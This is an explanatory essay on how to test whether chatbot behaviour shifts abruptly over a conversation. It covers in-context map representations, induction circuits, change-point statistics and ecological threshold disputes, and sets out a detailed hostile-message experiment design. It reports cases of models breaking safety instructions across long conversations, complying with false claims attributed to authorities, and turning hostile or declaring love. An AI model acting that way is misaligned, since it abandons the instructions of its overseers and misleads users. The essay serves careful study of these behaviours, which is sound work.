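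For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the activations over its recent appearances, then plotted the averages in the two dimensions along which they varied most. As the context grew, the plotted words formed a recognisable grid. In a version with the words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but almost opposite each other in a later one, matching their positions on the ring.

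To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar activations:

E = Σ A_ij |h_i − h_j|²

A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and h_i is the average activation for word i. The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly.

A model's behaviour can change to follow a new arrangement while the old one remains in its activations. The days of the week already form a ring in the model's activations, and Park and colleagues put them in a different order around a new ring. The model's predictions switched from the calendar order to the new one, although the calendar order remained visible in the two main dimensions of the activations and the new order appeared only in the next two.

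### Percolation or copying?

Accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster. Park and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the curve and took the point where the lines met as the transition. The transition came later in larger graphs, and its position followed a power law in graph size.

Park and colleagues suggest that the cause may resemble percolation. If someone adds links between unconnected points one at a time, only small clusters form at first. Once the share of links passes a critical value, one large cluster connects much of the graph. In the limit of an infinitely large graph, this is a true phase transition. Park and colleagues also show that minimising the energy can reveal a graph's shape only once its parts are connected, which would explain why the map appears when it does.

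They call the analogy "still loose". Their graphs are small, and a proper test of the scaling would need sizes that differ at least a hundredfold. An unbroken random walk always reveals links that join up, so the words it has visited form a single cluster from the start. Percolation would therefore have to describe the links that the model has registered, which they did not measure separately. Rings are also an awkward case for the analogy. Any two missing links cut a ring in two, so most of a large ring becomes connected only when nearly every link is present, yet accuracy on rings showed a similar bend.

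The bend is weak evidence of a true transition, since two straight lines fitted to a smooth curve will usually meet somewhere. Park and colleagues also compared the model with simple memorisation, in which it predicts perfectly from any word it has seen before and fails on the rest. If each of l words in the context comes at random from a graph of n words, the chance that a given word has already appeared is

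1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For a ring of 50 words, this is 64% after 50 words and 87% after 100. The model's accuracy matched neither this curve nor one that required two appearances. But both formulas assume perfect copying after a fixed number of appearances, so the mismatch doesn't rule out slower, less reliable copying. On honeycomb-shaped graphs, accuracy was generally below both curves, as expected if copying is imperfect.

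Memorisation also produces a power law, without any percolation. A given word has an even chance of having appeared after about 34 words of context in a graph of 50 words, and after about 69 in a graph of 100. The required context grows in proportion to the size of the graph, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

### Does the model use the map?

The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* gives evidence for a specific kind of copying, done by induction circuits. Some attention heads in the circuit add information about the previous word to each word's activations. Others use this information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text and predict it again. If "bird" once followed "apple" in a random walk, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears, which is always a valid step.

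Switching off 32 randomly chosen heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced its accuracy only from about 0.90 to about 0.85. Switching off the top 32 previous-word heads reduced it to about 0.30, and the words no longer formed a grid. Switching off the top 32 induction heads reduced it to about 0.40 even though the words still formed a grid, so the grid alone is not enough to produce the behaviour.

The grid might just be a by-product of the model's previous-word heads. A simple simulation gave each of the 16 words a random list of numbers, then added the average of its neighbours' lists. This step alone produced a grid. However, previous-word heads work from the start of the text, so they don't explain why the grid appears only after many words.

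Park and colleagues found some evidence that the map affects the model's predictions. They changed the activations for one word so that its position on the map matched another word's. On the square grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the second word 57% of the time when they adjusted two dimensions and 68% when they adjusted three, compared with 17% without the change. But this might work by making the copying circuit process the first word as if it were the second.

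Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that models infer the structure of the graph as well as copying. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found both arrangements in the activations at once, in separate directions. Steering in the direction that distinguished the two graphs moved predictions 45% of the way from the ring towards the grid, while steering in random directions had almost no effect.

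They also transplanted activations from a grid context into a ring context, after which the model favoured grid links that had never appeared in the ring context. But those links could have appeared in the grid context, so the transplanted activations may have contained the results of copying.

A model may form an accurate map and still make little use of it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026), four open models usually predicted a valid next word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a new reply, although the map in their activations was at least as accurate. On the four-by-four grid, they were right only about 40% of the time when they had to infer a rule such as "move two steps down" from examples, but some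 exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if it is present but does not affect the model's response. Their result suggests that a clear change in the activations during one message of a dialogue may have little effect on the next message.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, made such maps more useful by showing the model up to 32 solved examples before the question. Each example had its own walk and its own arrangement of words. Accuracy improved, although probes could recover the map equally well with or without the examples. The examples did change the map's location, since probes trained on activations recorded with examples failed on those recorded without them.

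They then erased the directions that held the map and, for comparison, random directions. The extra damage from erasing the map was greater when the model had seen solved examples, so it was relying more on the map.

### What would count as reorganisation

The best evidence of reorganisation would be interventions showing that the behaviour starts to depend on different internal variables at the point where it shifts. For example, erasing one variable might strongly affect hostile replies before the shift and have no effect afterwards, while erasing a second variable shows the reverse. If a single quantity had only grown, the same variable should matter throughout.

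Researchers should measure these effects in log-odds. On the probability scale, a variable whose role never changed could seem to become important suddenly, because erasing it would change the probability only a little early in the conversation but a lot halfway through the shift.

Researchers also need to choose the right variables. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), directions specific to one subject affected a model's answers much more than a general truth direction did. A probe that works well on many subjects may therefore miss the variable that controls the replies in a particular conversation.

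The main studies each supply part of this evidence:

| Study | Change in the activations | Evidence from intervention | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Scores for on-topic answers changed sign | Steering had the opposite effect after one of two conversations | Steering tested only at the start and end |
| Park and colleagues | Words formed a map of the graph | Moving a word on the map partly redirected predictions | The map formed shortly before accuracy rose quickly |
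| Lepori and colleagues | Words formed a similar map | None, but later tasks made little use of the map | No sudden shift tested |
| Matsutani and colleagues | The map moved to different directions | Erasing it did more damage when there were solved examples | Accuracy improved without a reported jump |

Matsutani and colleagues come closest, because they show that the relevant directions changed and that the model relied on them more afterwards. Repeating their erasure test at every turn of the chakras conversation could show whether the same happens in dialogue. If the answers flipped in the same turn that a different set of directions began to control them, that would be strong evidence of reorganisation. If the same directions controlled the answers throughout and only their values changed, the growing-quantity explanation would be enough.

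## How to design a test, and how threshold claims go wrong

Repeating an erasure test at every turn is worth the effort only if the shift is real. Noise, widely spaced measurements and changes in the software can all produce an apparent shift. Ecologists, who also look for tipping points in noisy records, have faced these problems for longer than people who study chatbots.

### The dispute over thresholds in ecology

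In 2020 a group of ecologists tested how often thresholds show up in data collected for other purposes. They took 36 sets of results from meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, with 4,601 measured responses to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and the loss of predators. If ecosystems commonly shift abruptly at some level of pressure, their responses should vary more beyond that level and might fall into two clusters. Responses changed with pressure in 23 of the 36 sets, but their spread changed significantly in only eight, and none had two clusters. The group concluded that ecologists should stop expecting to find thresholds that could guide conservation.

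This doesn't prove that thresholds are rare. When the group simulated data with thresholds and added moderate noise, the test for two clusters lost nearly all its power to find them. Two equal bell curves form a single peak if their centres are at most two standard deviations apart. Suppose a chatbot's replies cluster at 3 and 7 on a ten-point hostility scale. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 or more, a plot of the judge's scores will have only one peak.

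In a 2021 reply, four other researchers argued that there was already extensive evidence of thresholds in particular ecosystems, and that pooling would hide them because each ecosystem has its threshold in a different place. The original group answered that they had never denied thresholds exist. But a list of known cases can't show how common thresholds are, because a study that finds none is unlikely to be published on its own. *Special feature*, which introduces a set of papers on long ecological records, argues for the other side, citing several past ecosystems that reorganised when outside conditions changed.

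Reports about chatbots have the same publication bias. A newspaper will print a conversation in which a chatbot declares its love, but not the thousands in which it helps with recipes. So even a large collection of startling transcripts doesn't show how often conversations shift, or whether the shifts are usually sudden.

### Finding shifts that aren't there

Researchers often look for sudden changes with change-point methods, which search a series of measurements for moments when the average jumps. The standard versions assume that the random errors in successive measurements are independent. Conversations break this assumption because one hostile reply can encourage the next.

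The simplest description of this persistence is

x_t = φ × x_(t−1) + noise

where x_t is how far the measurement at turn t lies from its long-run average and φ is the autocorrelation, the share of one turn's departure that carries over to the next. With φ = 0.75, about a third of a departure remains after four turns. The average of ten successive measurements then varies about 2.2 times as much as it would if they were independent. A method that assumes independence can easily mistake such a run for a new level.

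Gallagher, Lund and colleagues (2021), in *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints*, measured how serious this error is. They simulated series of 500 points with no shifts and applied two popular methods, wild binary segmentation (WBS) and PELT. They then estimated the autocorrelation, removed it and ran the methods again. The table gives the average number of shifts that each method found:

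| Autocorrelation (φ) | WBS | PELT | WBS, corrected | PELT, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.9 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 16.0 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 30.8 | 12.7 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The correct number of shifts was always zero. The correction works well here, but it can remove real shifts. When the series had three shifts, each twice the series' standard deviation, the corrected methods found only 2.5 and 1.6 on average at φ = 0.75.

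The persistence that Simhi and colleagues measured in three open models corresponds to an autocorrelation of about 0.31 between consecutive replies. At that level, of the two change-point detection methods, WBS finds several false shifts in a long series, while PELT finds hardly any.

Searching for a shift at many points also creates false alarms, even without autocorrelation. Beaulieu and Killick (2018), in *Distinguishing Trends and Shifts from Memory in Climate Data*, tested STARS, a method common in climate science and oceanography. They set the error rate for each test to 5%, but STARS runs the test repeatedly, so it found shifts in over 34% of series that had neither shifts nor autocorrelation. It found shifts in 96% of series that had autocorrelation but no shifts.

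STARS also tends to split a steady trend into several flat steps, because they fit a slope better than one flat line does. A conversation that became slightly more hostile every turn could seem to pass through three or four regimes. Romano and Fearnhead (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, found that default methods also detect too many shifts when the average fluctuates between jumps. Their method allows for both this fluctuation and autocorrelation.

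Allowing for autocorrelation can lead to the opposite mistake of treating real shifts as strong persistence. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) gives an example with three real shifts and a true autocorrelation of 0.7. A description with no shifts scored slightly better than the correct one because a higher estimate of the autocorrelation, 0.75 instead of 0.69, accounted for the shifts.

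Beaulieu and Killick compared eight descriptions of each series, with and without trends, shifts and autocorrelation. They applied this method to the Pacific decadal oscillation, a pattern of sea temperatures that some researchers had described as jumping between two states in the 1940s and 1970s. The best description had a constant average and autocorrelation, with no shifts. In dialogue, too, a sudden shift should have to fit the data better than a trend, autocorrelation or a flat line.

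### Did the model snap?

*From Drift to Snap*, a student's post on the forum LessWrong, claims that a model's obedience to instructions breaks suddenly. The student ran 26 conversations with Llama-3.1-70B, of which 14 tested an instruction never to use contractions such as "don't" and 12 tested safety instructions. The model broke its instructions in 21 conversations, and the student classed 20 of these breaks as sharp. The most common breaking point was around turn 10.

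However, the author recorded the model's activations only at turns 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Suppose that the log-odds of a violation rise by 1 every turn and pass zero midway between turns 7 and 8. The probability of a violation at each turn would be:

| Turn | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 18% | 38% | 62% | 82% | 92% |

Someone who saw only turns 5 and 10 would see a jump from 8% to 92%. Turn 10 is also the second recording, so it is the earliest point at which comparing recordings could reveal a change. The post does not report fitting a gradual curve to the same data, so the results can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one lasting five turns.

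The schedule weakens another result. The author looked for growing fluctuations before the break, a possible sign of a tipping point, and found none. But if the break comes at the second recording, only one recording precedes it, which is too few to show fluctuations growing.

The paper also describes failure as an attractor, because the activations from broken conversations formed three clusters with a silhouette score of 0.606, compared with 0.209 for conversations that held. But a high score for three separate clusters, one of which had only one member, doesn't show that failures converge on one state. The study also didn't disturb any conversations to see whether they returned to the same state.

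The post reports that activations at turn 5 predicted eventual failure with 71.4% accuracy, and that two of the model's 80 layers did so with 85.7% accuracy. All 12 safety conversations broke, so nine of the 14 about contractions must have broken. The two accuracy figures match 10 and 12 correct predictions out of 14. If they do refer to those 14 conversations, always predicting a break would have been right nine times, one fewer than the 10 correct predictions from turn 5 activations. There are 3,160 ways to choose two layers from 80, so if the author picked the best pair after seeing the results, 12 out of 14 is weak evidence.

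The author calls the work exploratory and acknowledges the small sample, the single family of models and the lack of interventions. Its main claim would be fairly easy to check by recording every turn between 5 and 10.

### Thresholds beyond the end of the scale

*Measuring Epistemic Phase Transitions in LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerns single prompts, not conversations. Its author, Sardor Razikov, tested whether seven models would accept a false claim attributed to an authority. The strength of the authority, k, ran from 0 for none, through "an expert", an MIT professor and a Nobel laureate, to 1 for UNESCO and all the national academies. Razikov fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's answers:

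P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(k − k*)))

Here β sets the steepness, and k* is the strength at which the model would comply half the time. Razikov called k* the "Epistemic Curie Temperature", after the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism.

A reader, Clara Torres Latorre, objected that this was "just comparing a sigmoid to another sigmoid for aesthetic purposes" (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). Razikov agreed that the magnetic comparison was rhetorical and withdrew it, but maintained that the transition was sharp. The formula makes the log-odds of compliance a straight line in k, so it's a simple version of the growing-quantity explanation. If anything, a good fit would be evidence against a change of regime.

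A more basic problem is that the authority scale in *Epistemic Curie Benchmark (ECB)* (Razikov, 2026) stops at 1, but six of the seven fitted thresholds lie between 1.41 and 2.11. For those models, k* is an extrapolation to an authority stronger than UNESCO and every national academy combined. Measurements from the lower end of an S-shaped curve are a poor guide to its midpoint, because different combinations of β and k* can fit them about equally well.

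Only Llama-4-Scout had a threshold within the tested range, at 0.68. It complied 61% of the time when the authority was an invented Nobel laureate (k = 0.75). If its fitted curve passes through that point, compliance would rise from 10% to 90% over about 0.7 of the scale. That is more than two-thirds of the range Razikov tested, so the change is hard to call sharp.

Razikov also measured how much knowing the strength of the authority helps predict whether a model will comply. The highest value for any model was 0.058 bits, where 1 bit would predict compliance perfectly. A model that refused at the three lowest strengths and complied at the two highest would score about 0.97 bits if the prompts were spread evenly across strengths. The low value suggests that authority had a modest effect within the tested range.

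Both posts use "sharp" without giving a unit. The same change can be sharp relative to a whole conversation but gradual relative to a single turn. *Prolonged Instability Prior to a Regime Shift* describes an ecological record in which about 2,000 years of instability preceded a seemingly abrupt change. A claim about dialogue should give the width of the change, such as "from 10% to 90% within two turns", and the spacing of the measurements, because a study can't show that a change was narrower than the gap between measurements.

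The unit must also have a clear meaning. Turns and hostile messages can be counted, but the step from expert to professor may not be the same size as the step from professor to Nobel laureate. Spacing these labels differently would make the same shift in answers look sharper or more gradual.

### What else changes during a conversation

By turn 30 of an ordinary conversation, the context is much longer, the subject has often changed and the user may have lost patience. A graph of hostility against turns combines these effects. Researchers can separate length from tone by comparing calm and hostile conversations on the same subject, with short and long versions of each. They also need to check that the text added to lengthen a conversation is neutral. If a study tests whether a model follows an instruction, filler that repeats the instruction's wording could make the model more likely to follow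 it.

Commercial products make changes that users can't see. Anthropic's documentation, mentioned at the start, describes summarising the earlier parts of long conversations and dropping the oldest material. A company could also route a conversation to a different model partway through. Any of these can cause a real discontinuity, but it comes from the software around the model, so it is not emergence.

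Suppose a product keeps only the latest 8,000 tokens, each turn uses 400, and the user gave an important instruction in the first message. The context is full after 20 turns, and the instruction starts to drop out on the 21st. If each turn used 200 tokens, this would happen on the 41st. Doubling or halving message length is therefore a useful check. If the shift always comes at the same number of tokens, it probably has more to do with the software than with what the user wrote.

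Without the full context, a user can't rule out such causes. *Evidence of policy amplified context drift* describes a long chat in which the replies gradually became more cautious and recast earlier parts of the conversation in the same way. The user suggests training, summarising and memory handling as possible explanations but can't tell which is right.

Climate scientists have a similar problem with weather stations. According to CHANCE's *Changepoint Methods in Climatology*, moving a station by even 100 yards can shift its readings by several degrees. The main US stations average about six moves or changes of gauge per century, often on dates that users of the records don't know. *Good Practices and Common Pitfalls in Climate Time Series Changepoint Techniques* (Lund, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract a nearby station's readings. This largely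 cancels out real changes in the weather but leaves a jump caused by moving one station.

For a chatbot, the equivalent is a neutral conversation of the same length, sent through the same product at the same time. If both conversations change at the same turn, the software is the likely cause. It's better to compare the two curves than to subtract one from the other. Lund and colleagues explain that subtraction reduces noise only if the two series have a correlation above one half, and there is no reason to expect random sampling in two separate conversations to be correlated.

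### A complete experiment

Suppose researchers want to know how a user's hostile messages make a chatbot hostile. To rule out hidden changes in the software, they should run an open model on their own computers, with fixed weights and settings, and save the entire context before each reply.

Each conversation has 24 user messages on one subject, some hostile and some neutral, followed by three neutral messages that are always the same. The control variable is the number of hostile messages, h. Every hostile message has a neutral version of the same length, so changing h changes the tone but not the number of turns or the amount of text from the user. The hostile messages come in a random order, so that a large h doesn't also mean that the hostility was more recent. (Smaller sets with all the hostile messages first or last would test whether the shift reverses.)

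A pilot run at every fourth value of h from 0 to 24 shows roughly where hostility rises. The main run then tests every whole number across the rise and far enough beyond it to include a plateau on either side, perhaps 13 levels in all.

#### How many conversations?

If each conversation supplies one hostile or polite reply, the standard error of the share of hostile replies is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true share and n is the number of conversations:

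| Conversations per level | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.015 |

With 20 conversations per level and a true share of p = 0.5, the measured share would usually fall between about 0.3 and 0.7. The measured shares at two neighbouring levels with this same true share would differ by at least 20 percentage points about 27% of the time, which could easily look like a threshold on a graph.

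The researchers run 200 conversations at each of 13 levels, or 2,600 in total. At the end of each, they sample 50 possible replies to the same final message and have two judges score them. Each conversation then gets a continuous score, the log-odds of its hostile share of replies. The researchers add half a reply to both the hostile and polite counts to prevent infinite values, so a conversation with no hostile replies scores about −4.6. The 50 replies from one conversation can't replace 50 separate conversations because they all share the same history.

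The test should use two versions of the final message, such as a request for a museum's opening hours and a question about the chatbot's own opinions. If only a quantity grew, switching between versions should change the log-odds by the same amount before and after the shift. If the conversation entered a regime where the model's role matters more than the question, that amount should change.

#### Three descriptions to compare

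The researchers then fit three descriptions to the results. In the smooth one,

log-odds = b + γh + δr + u

where b is the starting point, γ is the effect of each hostile message, r is the number of hostile replies the model has already written, and u is a random difference between conversations. Fixing δ at zero gives plain accumulation, while a positive δ lets hostility reinforce itself. In the step description, the log-odds have one average below some value of h and another above it, again with random differences between conversations. The two-state description puts each conversation in either a polite or a hostile state, each with its own rate of hostile replies. Only the chance of being in the hostile state depends on h.

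These descriptions can give similar average curves but very different individual conversations. Halfway through the shift, the simplest smooth description predicts about 25 hostile replies in a conversation of 50, usually between 18 and 32. A two-state description with hostility rates of 2% and 98% predicts about 1 or about 49. The term u matters because large differences between conversations can also push many counts towards 0 or 50.

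The researchers fit each description to about two-thirds of the conversations, use it to predict the rest, and score it by its average surprise on the conversations it predicts. They must keep all 50 replies from a conversation in the same group. Otherwise, a description could score well because it was fitted to other replies from the same conversation.

The test needs to compare a step with a plausible smooth alternative. *Abrupt shifts in 21st-century plankton communities* identified abrupt shifts by comparing a step with a straight line using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), and counted only shifts above a minimum size. This is reasonable for finding large changes, but it would be biased against the growing-quantity explanation. Suppose that the log-odds rise by 1 each turn from −10 to 10. The probabilities then follow a smooth S-shaped curve, but a step fits them better than a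 straight line by about 9 AIC points, only because a straight line is the wrong smooth alternative.

If the step or two-state description fits best, there is a threshold or there are clusters, but not necessarily a new regime. The researchers would still need to run the prediction test described earlier, comparing levels below and above the shift and including the effect of the final question. With 50 replies from each of 200 conversations, even a hostility rate of 0.5% gives about 50 hostile replies per level, which should be enough to estimate the early rule.

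#### Testing the analysis on made-up data

Before looking at the real results, researchers should run the entire analysis on simulated conversations that contain no jumps. As a precedent, *Global impacts of the 1980s regime shift* compares the shifts found in 72 real series with those the same method found in artificial series with trends and autocorrelation.

For dialogue, researchers should simulate data from the smooth description, with the same levels, number of conversations, persistence and judging errors as the experiment. They can generate a thousand such data sets and set the cut-off so that the analysis reports a shift in only 5% of them. They should then check this rate on new simulations. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) similarly uses a 5% false-positive rate and separate data for setting the threshold and evaluating the method.

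They also need to simulate data with a real jump. If the analysis detects the jump only 30% of the time, a negative result would be weak evidence against one, and they would need more conversations or more reliable judges. The ecologists' simulations showed that their test for two clusters had this weakness.

Before the main run, researchers should write down the score, levels, competing descriptions, cut-off and main comparison. They should use the pilot only to choose the levels. They should also analyse every conversation, including those that never shifted. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* warns that choosing cases because they shifted can create apparent warning signs, even when a random shock caused the shift.

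Finally, they should repeat the experiment with scripted replies in place of the model's own, and with neutral padding that doubles the length of every message. The main explanations predict different results, and the last column applies if the same conversations run through a commercial product:

| Measurement | A quantity grew | It also reinforced itself | The regime changed | The software changed something |
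|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds as h rises | Steady slope, perhaps flattening | Steeper near the shift | The early rule stops predicting well | No jump tied to h |
| Effect of the final question on the log-odds | Same before and after | Same before and after | Changes | May change |
| Hostile replies out of 50, halfway through | One cluster in log-odds | Possibly two clusters | Two clusters, or one if the change is gradual | Similar in conversations of equal length |
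| Scripted replies | Same kind of curve | Extra steepness and clusters disappear | New rule may remain | Shift remains |
| Hostile messages first, then an equal number of friendly ones | Little hostility left, or an amount that grows gradually with the number of messages | Possibly a large amount left past a tipping point | Possibly a large amount left | Depends on what the software kept |
| Every message twice as long | Shift at about the same h | Shift at about the same h | Shift at about the same h | Shift after about half as many turns if the context overflowed |
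| Erasing an internal variable | The same variable matters throughout | The same variables matter throughout | Different variables matter after the shift | Can't be compared if the model was replaced |
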